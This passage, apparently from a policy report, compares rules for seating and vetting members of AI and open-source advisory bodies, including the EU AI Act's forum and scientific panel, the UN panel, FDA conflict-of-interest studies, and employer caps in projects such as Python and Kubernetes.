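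Metzinger and Pachl were on the losing side of this dispute, and the head of Digitaleurope declined to give Klöver and Fanta another account of it. Some details also make it less clear that industry acted as a bloc. Bergmann, an industry member, helped to draft the red lines. A separate section on long-term risks, including systems that might escape human control, was dropped after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best document of their kind anywhere.

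Half the seats would not have given industry a majority, but the group was supposed to work by consensus, so industry could keep a sentence out without one. The academics' threat did not depend on a majority either. More ethicists would have strengthened the case for red lines without guaranteeing that any survived. Members of this group also had the right to attach a dissent, but companies can ignore a dissent attached to guidelines more easily than a prohibition in the main text.

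### The AI Act's advisory forum

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, replaced this loose aim with a legal duty for one of its advisory bodies, the advisory forum set up by Article 67. The forum's membership must be "balanced with regard to commercial and non-commercial interests", and its commercial members must be balanced between small and medium-sized enterprises and other companies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) says this is meant to stop any one category of interests from dominating the advice. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once. Five European bodies have permanent seats: the Fundamental Rights Agency, the cybersecurity agency ENISA and three standards organisations.

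The European Commission selected 174 members for the AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applications and announced them on 1 June 2026. How balanced the membership appears depends on who classifies the members. According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), 36 of the 174 represent organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL, a civil society organisation with its own member on the forum, argues that this share, about a fifth, falls short of the balance the Act requires.

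The figure supports the complaint but does not settle it. Universities and public research institutes can also count as non-commercial, so the non-commercial share may be well above a fifth. But trade associations often register as non-profits, and any among the 36 would reduce the public-interest share. Article 67 sets no ratio, and the Commission both appoints the members and judges whether they are balanced. Anyone who challenged the appointments in court would have to show imbalance without a required ratio to compare them with.

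The Commission was also late in filling the seats. It finished choosing members nine months after applications closed. By then it had already worked on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI without the forum, so the rule for dividing seats gave no group a voice in that work.

Open source fits awkwardly into the two commercial categories and the non-commercial one. A company that releases open weights is commercial, and a foundation that looks after open-source code is usually non-commercial, even if large companies fund much of its work. A volunteer who maintains a popular tool might belong to neither kind of organisation. One member with a clear connection to open source is Zuzanna Warso, whom the think tank Open Future (2026) announced as its representative. Open Future campaigns for open access to data and knowledge, but it holds its seat as one non-profit among many, and no rule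 would require the Commission to replace it with another open-source organisation if it left.

The balance between company sizes helps protect startups that build on open models. The EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise limits staff and finances and counts a parent company's resources, so a subsidiary of Microsoft could not qualify as a small firm. But an investor holding less than 25% does not usually affect the calculation, so a startup could depend on a large company's money and cloud computing and still fill a small firm's seat.

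The forum also divides its leadership between commercial and non-commercial members. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected two co-chairs: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, for the non-commercial side, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, for the commercial side. Neither works for a large AI developer. The forum has limited control over its subjects, since it prepares opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, a committee of national representatives. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that its AI Office, which enforces the rules on large models, presented possible topics for advice. Members then chose between discussing AI companions and AI agents. Open-source members who want the forum to advise on releasing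 weights will have to persuade officials to request it.

### The AI Act's scientific panel

Article 68, by contrast, keeps AI companies off the scientific panel it creates. The panel supports enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, including by alerting the AI Office to serious risks. Members serve in a personal capacity and must have expertise in AI and "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models".

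The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 in its call for candidates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, every EU member state has at least one expert, no country has more than three, and at least 80% of the experts must come from the EU and its closest partner countries. The Commission's published list includes ten people from elsewhere, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work in academia, and the rest work in research organisations, civil society organisations or bodies linked to the public sector. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel.

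This is the strictest of the rules towards large firms, since nobody employed by Meta or Google can join. The Commission checks for conflicts and publishes the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can look for ties it has missed. The test concerns present independence more than past employment, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Former staff can explain how a developer operates, although their knowledge goes out of date quickly.

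The rule is just as strict towards small open developers. Under the AI Act, an organisation can be a provider even if it gives its model away, so a non-profit that publishes its own weights is in the same category as OpenAI, and its staff would have trouble meeting the independence test. Academics who study other people's open models don't have this problem, and they will probably do most of the explaining when the panel discusses open release. They know how to examine published weights, but few have had to decide whether to publish a model that could cause harm.

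Panel members represent only themselves, so none of them speaks for open source. The Act leaves that role to the forum. This division is sensible as long as the forum is also heard on questions that look purely technical, such as when a modified open model counts as a new one. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control and AI systems that improve themselves. Decisions about open weights could depend on its conclusions, and open-weight developers have no seat on the panel from which to contest them.

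### Open-source foundations on the Cyber Resilience Act group

Open-source organisations have their own seats on the expert group for the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of software and connected devices. The law places lighter duties on "stewards", organisations that support open-source software without selling it, so the Commission needed advice from people who do that work. *CRA Expert Group Composition* (2024), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published shortly before the group first met, listed four non-governmental organisations among the members: the Apache Software Foundation, the Eclipse Foundation, OpenSSF and ANEC, a consumer body.

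Three of those four seats went to open source, and none went to a company directly. This gives open-source projects a recognised place, which they lack in the AI forum. Foundations also have paid staff to do the preparation that volunteers rarely have time for. However, the Commission chose this arrangement when it selected members, and the general expert-group rules would have allowed a different one.

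Large companies fund the foundations' projects or take part in them. OpenSSF belongs to the Linux Foundation, and its funders include Google and Microsoft. The Eclipse Foundation runs a working group on open-source compliance with more than 50 members, including Google, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and Red Hat, which IBM owns. The Eclipse Foundation describes its participation in the expert group as one way the working group can "represent open source perspectives" to regulators. The companies can therefore reach the Commission through a seat in the non-governmental category.

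This arrangement does not necessarily conceal industry's interests. Companies maintain a great deal of open-source software, and a foundation that ignored them would represent its projects badly. The Eclipse Foundation describes its governance as neutral between vendors, and its corporate members and volunteers may agree on most security questions. The register of expert groups does not show what happens when they disagree. The rules also do not stop a foundation from nominating an employee of a corporate member as its representative. The Commission can refuse a nominee it considers inappropriate, but it has to justify the refusal by the criteria it set for the group, and those criteria need not mention employment outside the foundation.

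### The United Nations panel and the International AI Safety Report

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The panel summarises research for governments and can describe the risks of open weights, but it cannot recommend policies such as restricting them.

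The limit of two members with the same affiliation is the closest of these rules to a cap on seats for one employer. It keeps any single company to a twentieth of the panel, but many companies with the same aims could each have two members, and AI developers are not excluded as they are from the EU panel. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, which helps others judge what a company scientist says. They are appointed in a personal capacity, so no seat belongs to open source or any other interest.

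For open-weight models, the nationality limit may matter more than the limit on affiliations. The six top-ranked open-weight developers are all Chinese, so at least four would have nobody on the panel even if China's two places both went to their staff. The same limit prevents one country from dominating a global panel.

The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They include Bengio, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. Wang's career shows why affiliation is hard to count, since a founder may keep ties to a company long after taking a post elsewhere. Bengio also sits on the EU panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Each body's rules cover only its own members, so they provide no check on whether the same few experts advise all of them.

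The advisory panel behind the International AI Safety Report relies on governments to balance its membership. Each participating country, large or small, nominates one person, as do the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The nominees comment on drafts, while Bengio and the writers decide what the report concludes. Companies cannot apply for a seat, but a government may nominate a company scientist. Giving each country one seat is fair between states but does not ensure that anyone represents users, volunteers or startups.

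Companies and civil society groups have also commented on drafts of the report without holding seats. An open-source council could copy this arrangement. It would get technical corrections from the developers of the largest models and leave the final wording to people who do not work for those developers.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who enforces it | What it prevents | What it lets through | Can a large firm's employee speak for open source? |
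|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Advisory Committee Act | Agencies, and courts that disagree about their role | A committee with only one point of view | Several seats for one company; private drafting in subcommittees | Yes |
| EU expert-group rules | The Commission, with scrutiny by the Ombudsman | Most selection without a public call | Lopsided groups if few others apply; meetings with only some members | Yes, as a Type B member or for a Type C organisation |
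| EU advisory forum, Article 67 | The Commission | A forum of large companies alone | Any ratio the Commission considers balanced; firms' influence through non-profits they fund | Yes, from a commercial seat or as a foundation's representative |
| EU scientific panel, Article 68 | The Commission, helped by published declarations | Current staff of AI providers | Former staff; a panel without open-weight developers | No, if the firm provides AI |
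| Cyber Resilience Act group | The Commission, under the expert-group rules | Nothing beyond those rules, though open-source foundations have seats | Corporate influence through the foundations | Yes, if a foundation nominates one and the Commission accepts |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General and the General Assembly | More than two members from one country or affiliation | Pairs of members from many companies with a shared interest | Only in a personal capacity |
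| International AI Safety Report panel | The nominating governments and organisations | Several nominees from one country | Company scientists whom a government prefers | Only if a government or organisation nominates one |

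## Handling conflicts of interest by disclosure, recusal or exclusion

Some members of a council will have a stake in its advice, however its seats are divided. The council can publish that stake, keep the member out of particular discussions, offer a seat without a vote, hear the person only as a witness, or refuse to appoint them. The stricter options generally deprive the council of more expertise, and people have found ways around all of them.

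### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the least disruptive option because nobody has to leave. Candidates for the EU's scientific panel on AI complete a form attached to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). They list jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, research support and public positions from the past five years, along with current investments, intellectual property and any relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children. Officials then decide whether any of these amounts to a conflict. Some good candidates may decline because the Commission would publish their family's interests online.

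Managing conflicts of interest depends on members filling in their disclosure forms honestly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice on new drugs from committees of outside experts. FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they rely on what members disclose and do not check other sources (GAO, *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026). CSPI (2024), a consumer group, criticized the FDA's draft guidance on apparent conflicts for not mentioning Open Payments, a federal database of what drug and device companies pay doctors. That database covers only medicine, so an AI council would have to ask companies whom they pay and compare the answers with members' forms.

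Members can also follow disclosure rules and reveal very little. In 2002 the FDA began asking advisory committee members to give the value of each tie and to state whether it was with the company under review or a competitor, but they did not have to name the competitor. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) found that the share of disclosures of competitor ties that named the competitor then fell from 54% to 1%.

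Recusal goes further than disclosure. Before each meeting, FDA officials compare the agenda with members' interests and keep out anyone with a conflict, unless the agency grants a waiver because the stake is small or it needs the person's expertise badly enough. A separate authorisation covers members whose ties only give the appearance of bias. GAO examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA had sent 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorisations. It publishes the waivers but not the authorisations, so outsiders can't judge whether those seven decisions were reasonable.

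Recusal may remove the person who knows most about the subject. Lurie and colleagues mention that no cardiologist attended a meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

For councils that write general guidance, the US recusal rule has a large exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) lets individual experts on federal advisory committees take part in general matters that affect their employer only as one of a class. In the official example, a chemist whose employer is developing an AIDS vaccine helps write standards for AIDS vaccine trials. By the same reasoning, a Meta engineer could help write guidance on testing open-weight models. The exemption does not cover stock in the employer or, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government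 Employees*, independent contractors.

Officials can also avoid conflict checks by appointing members as representatives. Many of the ethics laws apply to individual experts on federal committees but not to representatives, as the Office of Government Ethics' *Appointment to Advisory Committee as "Representative" versus SGE* (2003) explains. In 2004 GAO found that at least three agencies appointed most or all of their members as representatives even when the agencies wanted independent advice. Some of these members supposedly represented their field of expertise. GAO recommended that agencies review such appointments and later marked the recommendation as implemented. To find out which rules apply to a council, a reader can start with its members' letters of appointment.

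### Seats without a vote, hearings and exclusion

An FDA drug committee may include one non-voting member who represents industry and is not covered by the conflict rules. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of an industry representative who discusses a company's new lens implant while working for a competitor and owning stock in that competitor. The committee can use her knowledge without giving her a vote, but she keeps much of her influence because a persuasive speaker can change several members' votes. In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust.

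On a council that works by consensus, a non-voting member may have as much influence as an ordinary member unless the rules also stop them from drafting text or blocking agreement.

A council can instead exclude industry from membership and hear from companies as witnesses. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the scientific panel can hold a hearing with outside groups if at least three members request it and the chair and secretariat agree. The European Commission must publish a list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. The panel can learn a good deal this way only if its members know what to ask. A company employee on the panel might volunteer that a proposed test is easy to cheat, whereas a witness can answer the questions asked and leave that out.

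Companies can also influence hearings by helping friendly witnesses attend. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which drug companies had flown in someone who spoke in the public part of an FDA meeting. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found that speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. The money need not have changed anyone's opinion, since companies may pay for the travel of patients who already like the drug. Either way, the committee hears an unrepresentative set of witnesses. An AI council should require every witness to state who paid for their work and travel.

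Full exclusion keeps anyone with financial ties off a council. The EU panel applies a limited form, barring anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one. An earlier draft would have required members to have no conflicts of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). California's proposed Board would have banned financial interests in the companies it regulated, which is stricter on shares than the EU panel's rule.

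Exclusion removes the people who currently train and release models, so the knowledge lost is the hardest to replace. Candidates can get around the EU rule by resigning shortly before they apply, because the rule sets no waiting period. The regulation also refers to contracts "which could affect" a member's independence, and a candidate could argue that a small contract would not. The Commission's call for candidates omits that qualification.

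Excluding people with financial ties also does not address strong prior opinions. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial conflicts of interest. An academic who has spent years arguing for or against open release may be harder to persuade than a company engineer.

### Ties that declaration forms miss

The EU form is better suited to AI than many such forms, because it covers "non-monetary support" for research, which would include donated computing. But applicants do not have to state how much any support was worth. They must also declare support for their whole research body as well as their own, so nearly every professor at a large university may have to answer yes. Readers then can't tell a professor whose laboratory depends on Google from one whose colleagues elsewhere in the university once received a grant.

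The table lists AI-related ties that an ordinary form can miss and the information that would reveal them.

| Tie | How a form can miss it | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Options and unvested shares in a private company have no market price to compare with a threshold | All shares and options in AI companies, whatever their current value |
| Research grants | The money goes to a university or laboratory | Each company's share of the member's own research budget |
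| Donated computing | It arrives as credits, often in a project's name | The supplier, the value at list prices and how soon the supplier could withdraw it |
| Consulting | Payment passes through an intermediary, or the contract ended before the period covered | All clients in the past five years, including indirect ones |
| A promised job | Nobody has signed a contract | Any discussions about future work, with a duty to report new ones |

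The EU form's threshold for investments is €10,000, or 5% of the votes in a company. An employee of an AI startup could hold options worth almost nothing today but a great deal after a stock market listing. Donated computing can make a laboratory dependent on the supplier, since it may be unable to finish its experiments if the donations stop.

The FDA requires members to disclose jobs, consulting and grants that they are still negotiating. The EU form has no specific question about negotiations, but it has a general one about anything else that might undermine members' independence, and members must report changes, including "upcoming activities". An informal understanding that a company will hire someone after their term could go unreported on both forms. A waiting period before members can join an affected company would reduce the temptation, but it might also put off younger researchers,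 who have the most to lose by ruling out future employers.

Money can also reach a member through a nonprofit. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, searched for the advocacy groups in which the public's representatives at FDA meetings were active, and then for those groups' donors. At 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the donors included the company whose drug was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these links changed any votes. They noted that members would report such links in a section of the FDA's form titled "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form.

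For the same reason, a member from an open-source foundation should declare its main funders as well as their own income.

### The Oxford proposal for the UN panel

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended combining exclusion with a formal channel for industry. They wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2025, while the UN was still negotiating the panel's design. The draft resolution required experts to disclose their interests but did not exclude company employees.

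Under the proposal, an Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people would write the main report. Nobody could join while working for a company or government, or while earning significant consulting income from either, but former employees could join. A separate industry advisory council would include large and small developers and companies that use AI. It would meet at least three times a year and comment on the draft report. It could add footnotes only if its members agreed unanimously. A civil society council would have the same rights.

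The exclusion was partial. Four working groups of 15 to 20 outside experts each would supply the evidence for the report, and up to three members of each group could have ties to industry or civil society.

Morse and colleagues argued that independent authors would give the report scientific credibility. They also thought that companies, which have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks", would share more of it at regular meetings. Keeping the industry council separate from the authors also lets readers compare the council's comments with the final text, if the panel publishes both. When company employees help write the first draft, outsiders cannot tell which sentences they changed.

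One objection to the split is that experts without current industry ties might not recognise a misleading answer from a company. Companies might also share less with a committee they cannot join. Another problem is that the definition of a tie covers jobs and consulting but does not mention shares, grants or donated computing. A former employee with valuable stock might therefore count as having no tie, as might a professor whose laboratory runs on a company's servers. The proposal also refers to "significant indirect ties" but does not explain whether that phrase covers such cases.

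The decision rules also create two problems. The working groups would decide by consensus, so three experts with industry ties could delay a text that everyone else supported. Morse and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the groups to include all credible positions. The unanimity rule for footnotes would prevent one company from using the report to advertise its views, but would also let any large developer block a footnote that every small one wanted. Open-weight and closed developers would seldom agree on a footnote about releasing weights.

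The UN chose disclosure and a limit on shared affiliations, without excluding industry. The Oxford model would still suit an open-source council if the council's founders allowed a minority of the industry group to publish its own comments and decided where open-source maintainers belong. The proposal gives maintainers no place of their own, so a volunteer might end up in the civil society council and a paid maintainer of the same model in the industry one.

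### What the drug-committee studies found

The choice between these rules depends partly on whether members with company ties behave differently. The best measurements come from FDA drug committees, which vote in public. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA's actions matched those votes 88% of the time between 2010 and 2021. The agency and its committees may often agree because they see the same evidence, but companies still have good reason to care who votes.

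Lurie and colleagues studied the transcripts of 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a financial tie. Recusals made up only 1% of members' appearances. To look for bias, the researchers recalculated the results of 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a specific product, leaving out the people who had ties. This never changed which side won, but it made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four. At the remaining meetings, there was nobody with ties to leave out.

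They then compared individuals within the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes. People with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than people without one (relative risk 1.10, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). People with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to do so. Ties to the drug's maker showed no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could be used for that comparison. The competitor result is surprising because a member with a stake in a rival might be expected to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any tie might indicate a favourable attitude to industry in general, or that the FDA had already screened out the people closest to the drug's maker.

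Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She also separated members who had ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from those who also had ties to its competitors. The odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high in the first group as among members without ties. If members without ties were evenly split, about 60% of the first group would vote in favour. For members with ties to both, the odds ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically significant.

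Among FDA advisory committee members, votes in a sponsor's favour were most strongly associated with sitting on an advisory board for that sponsor alone. The odds ratio was 4.97, equivalent to the chance of a favourable vote rising from 50% to 83%. Members who owned a stake in the sponsor alone, or were its paid speakers, also tended to vote more favourably, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release from The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study.

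One explanation is that an expert who works for several rivals can risk disappointing any one of them. Another is that companies choose their advisers, and a sponsor may choose people who already believe in its drug. The study can't separate these explanations because the ties weren't assigned at random. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and that simply counting them would sacrifice some good along with the bad.

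Later research has not settled the question. A 2017 study co-written by Lurie found no association between votes at meetings from 2008 to 2014 and the ties that the FDA treats as only an appearance of bias, although CSPI acknowledges that the study had limited statistical power. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Gentilini and colleagues described the evidence on members' votes as mixed.

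Cooper and Golec also provide the best evidence on the drawbacks of exclusion. After Congress restricted the participation of members with conflicts, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and votes for approval rose. Legislators had presumably expected fewer votes for approval. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the result suggests that a committee without ties won't necessarily be tougher on companies.

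### From drug votes to AI guidance

The finding about ties to several firms may not hold for an AI council. A drug's sponsor and its competitors want different outcomes from a vote on that drug, so a member's ties to both may cancel out. AI firms that are rivals on one question can be allies on another. Meta and OpenAI, for example, both opposed SB 1047. A member who consults for both might have balanced views on restricting open weights but not on developers' liability for harm. Councils should therefore assess members' ties separately for each question.

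The studies also provide little evidence about full-time employees. Most of the ties they measured were investments, consulting and grants, and Lurie and colleagues left industry employees out of their analysis. A company engineer on an AI council depends on one firm for nearly all their income. Pham-Kanter's results for exclusive ties are a reason for caution about such dependence, but she did not measure the effect of a salary.

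When a council writes general guidance, companies have less to gain from any one vote and more to gain from small changes in wording, which votes would not reveal. Committees that discuss general questions are a closer parallel, and their record on disclosure is poor. Lurie and colleagues found that members and consultants had ties in 34% of their appearances at general meetings, compared with 23% at meetings about a product. The transcripts gave no details for 60% of the ties at general meetings and 14% of those at product meetings.

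Ties to industry can matter at general meetings too. In 2005 the FDA convened one on the risks of three painkillers, and members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. One meeting can't show how common this is, especially one that drew attention because of its result.

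The European Medicines Agency's main committee on human medicines writes general guidelines, which makes it more like an AI council. *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency* classed 14% to 18% of the committee's members as having industry conflicts at the time of three guidelines. For the schizophrenia guideline, two of the six members with conflicts had ties to companies that had commented on the draft. This does not show that either member changed the text, but an AI council could easily compare its own members' declarations with the list of companies commenting on its guidance and publish the matches.

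Recorded votes would also help. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, preferred discussions of general issues to votes on single products. But at a 2024 session on reforming the committees, speakers from industry, public interest groups and universities urged the agency to keep the votes because they made the committees accountable, according to Pink Sheet's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. If an AI council recorded votes on disputed paragraphs, researchers could test for bias as Lurie and Pham-Kanter did.

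### One maintainer under each rule

Suppose a cloud company employs someone full time to maintain an open-weight model that a small nonprofit publishes. The company supplies the project's computing, pays the maintainer partly in shares and earns money by hosting open models. A council is writing guidance on the tests that developers should run before releasing weights and the checks that hosts should make afterwards.

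Under **disclosure**, the maintainer takes part in everything and votes. Declaring only "open-source maintainer" would be accurate but would leave out what readers need to know: the salary, the shares, the computing, and whether the company reviews the maintainer's public statements.

**Recusal.** As an individual expert on a US federal committee, the maintainer could discuss general test methods despite the salary. The shares might require a waiver unless the holding was small enough for a separate exemption. Checks by hosts are more difficult, because the guidance might affect the employer in a special way if only two or three companies could host models of the size in question. In that case, the maintainer should leave the room. Similarly, under the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee on leave from a university can't help design a grant programme that only two or three universities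 could realistically win. The maintainer would also have to leave if the committee reviewed their own model.

A council can give a maintainer who works for a cloud company a non-voting seat, so that the maintainer can explain how releases work in practice but can't vote on the guidance. If the council labels the seat "industry", open source loses a representative, but labeling it "open source" leaves volunteers represented only by a cloud company's employee.

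**An evidence-only group.** Under the Oxford proposal, the maintainer could join the industry council alongside the employer's competitors, any one of which could veto a footnote. The maintainer might also qualify for one of the three places in a working group for experts with outside ties, and would have more influence over the text there.

**Exclusion.** The EU panel would reject the maintainer if the cloud company provided any AI system, as most large ones do. A company that only rented out computing might not count as a provider, but the nonprofit that publishes the model probably would, so a contract with the nonprofit could exclude the maintainer even without the cloud job. Resigning before applying would satisfy the employment test, but the old job would stay on the declaration for five years, and the Commission could still restrict the maintainer's role.

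Recusal from the hosting question, with a full public declaration, suits this case best. The council keeps a member who knows how open models reach their users, and that member takes no part in the item from which their employer has the most to gain. The council would still need a maintainer with no such employer. If it limits seats per employer, it should count this seat as the cloud company's.

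## Limiting the seats of any one employer, as open-source communities do

An employer cap limits how many seats people from one company, or from companies under common ownership, may hold. Open-source software projects use caps because companies pay many of their contributors. The Node.js project, whose software runs JavaScript programs outside web browsers, says that people whose employers sponsor their time do most of its work. Excluding them would leave the project with few experienced leaders, so its rules let them serve but limit how many votes one company's staff can hold.

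The committees described here run projects and make binding decisions. An advisory council has less power, but it can copy their rules with few changes.

### Limits in four projects

The core developers of the programming language Python elect a five-member Steering Council, and at most two members can work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates have the same employer, the sixth-place candidate replaces the lowest-ranked of the three. *PEP 13* (2018), the project's governing document, explains that "the mere appearance of any one company dominating Python development" could erode trust, even if the members are trustworthy.

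The rule dates from 2018, when Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, gave up the final say over the language. Developers chose a system proposed by Nathaniel Smith and Donald Stufft and based on a governance document for Django, a web framework written in Python. Victor Stinner, who had proposed a three-member committee instead, worried in a forum thread at the time, *Flaw in PEP 8015 vote for Steering Committee*, that two members from one company could "send the wrong signal". Stefan Krah wanted only one candidate per company and added that a company employing 20% of the voters would have some influence anyway. Python's cap applies only to seats, so it doesn't address the influence a company has through its voters.

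Kubernetes, which manages software running across many computers, limits employers' influence through its election policy. No company can hold more than one-third of the seats on the Steering Committee, a limit that was also in an earlier version of the policy. Candidates need endorsements from three voters with three different employers, and companies may not campaign for their own staff. The committee replaced a seven-member group of founders and senior contributors who wrote the first governance rules, according to Kubernetes' *2018 Steering Committee Election Cycle Kicks Off* (2018).

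Each top-level team in the Rust programming language project sends one representative to the project's Leadership Council. The Rust Project's *Leadership Council* limits each company to one representative if the council has five or fewer, and to two if it has six or more. Rust has seven such teams, so the limit is two. The rules grew out of RFC 3392, the proposal that created the council.

In 2014, some Node.js developers started a rival version, io.js, because they were unhappy with how the company Joyent ran the project. The two reunited under a foundation in 2015. Today, the Node.js *Technical Steering Committee (TSC) Charter* limits any one company to one-fourth of the voting members.

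| Project | Limit | Who counts as one company | What happens if a job change or takeover breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2 of 5 | People with the same employer; no rule on subsidiaries | One or more members must resign, and the council may appoint replacements |
| Kubernetes | One-third, or 2 of 7 | Committee members who are not involved decide unclear cases, such as subsidiaries | Members resign; if too few agree to, everyone from that company leaves and voters hold a special election |
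| Rust | 1 on a council of up to five, 2 on a larger one | People with substantial income from the same company or closely related ones | One member steps down; if they cannot agree who, a random draw decides |
| Node.js | One-fourth of voting members | People affiliated with the same company; no further definition | One or more members lose their vote at once but can stay as non-voting members |

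Rust's definition of affiliation is the most useful for an AI council. It covers anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from a company as an employee, a contractor or the recipient of a major sponsorship. It counts subsidiaries and firms connected through "substantial ownership interests" as related companies. A maintainer whose salary comes from a nonprofit would therefore count as affiliated with a cloud company that was their main sponsor. Python's wording, which covers only a member's employer, would probably not apply in that case. Even Rust's version was open to dispute, and in August 2024 the council was looking into "clarifications and changes to affiliation limits", according to the Rust Project's *Leadership Council September Representative Selections* (2024).

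The projects also differ on who has to leave. Stinner disliked asking the member whose term ended soonest to resign after an acquisition, and PEP 13 leaves the choice to the members affected. Rust adds that the employer must not influence the choice, and lets the outgoing representative stay for up to three months while their team finds a successor. The Kubernetes rule is harsher. Colleagues who can't agree on a resignation all lose their seats, which gives them a strong reason to agree. The Node.js remedy suits an advisory council best, because it takes effect immediately and lets the council keep the member's knowledge, although the member also keeps some influence.

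### The arithmetic of a seven-seat committee

The Kubernetes committee has seven seats, and one company can hold no more than a third of them, which limits it to two. According to the Kubernetes charter, passing a motion takes a majority of the full membership, or four votes, so a company with two seats needs two more votes from members outside the company.

More generally, if each company can hold up to *c* seats and a decision needs *m* votes, the smallest number of companies that can pass it without other votes is *m* divided by *c*, rounded up. Here that is 4 ÷ 2, or two companies. This assumes that the rules correctly identify which companies are separate.

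| Who fills the seats | Seats they can hold | Can they pass a motion alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 2 | No |
| Two unrelated companies | 4 | Yes, if they agree |
| A parent and its subsidiary, counted together | 2 | No |
| A parent and its subsidiary, counted separately | 4 | Yes |

Suppose two unrelated companies each hold two seats on a seven-member committee, and one buys the other. A single corporate group now employs a majority of the committee. Under the Kubernetes rules, the three uninvolved members decide by majority vote whether the subsidiary is independent. If they decide it is, the group keeps its majority. If not, two of its four members have to leave. The three may be reluctant to remove colleagues from a group they must go on working with, so a council that expects its members' employers to buy one another would do better to define independence in advance.

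A minority can also have more power than its share of seats suggests. Removing a Kubernetes committee member takes six of seven votes, so two members from the same company can protect each other by voting no. Python's council needs four of its five votes to expel a core developer, so two members from one company can block that too.

Python's recusal rule makes this worse. Members with a conflict of interest must abstain, and a motion passes with a majority of those who do not abstain. If two of the five members abstain, two colleagues from the same company form a majority of the remaining three. An advisory council that combines recusal with a cap should require a minimum number of votes in favour, as Kubernetes does.

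A limit of one-fourth is stricter than one-third because two companies can then hold at most half the votes, so passing anything by majority takes at least three companies. With eight voting members on the Node.js committee, for example, each company can have two votes and a majority is five. But the number of votes each company can have depends on the size of the committee. If one of those eight members leaves, two members from the same company hold two of seven votes, which is more than one-fourth, so one of them must lose their vote.

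Small differences in wording can also change how many seats a company may hold. The Kubernetes policy first permits "a maximum of one-third" and then requires officials to remove members until a company has less than one-third. Both versions allow a company two seats on a seven-seat committee, but on a nine-seat committee the first allows three and the second allows two.

Limiting an employer's seats doesn't help much if a single objection can stop a decision. Rust's council adopts a proposal only when all but two of its representatives have approved it and nobody has an unresolved objection. A company with one seat can't push a proposal through, but its employee can hold up one that the other six representatives support.

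### Apache's individuals

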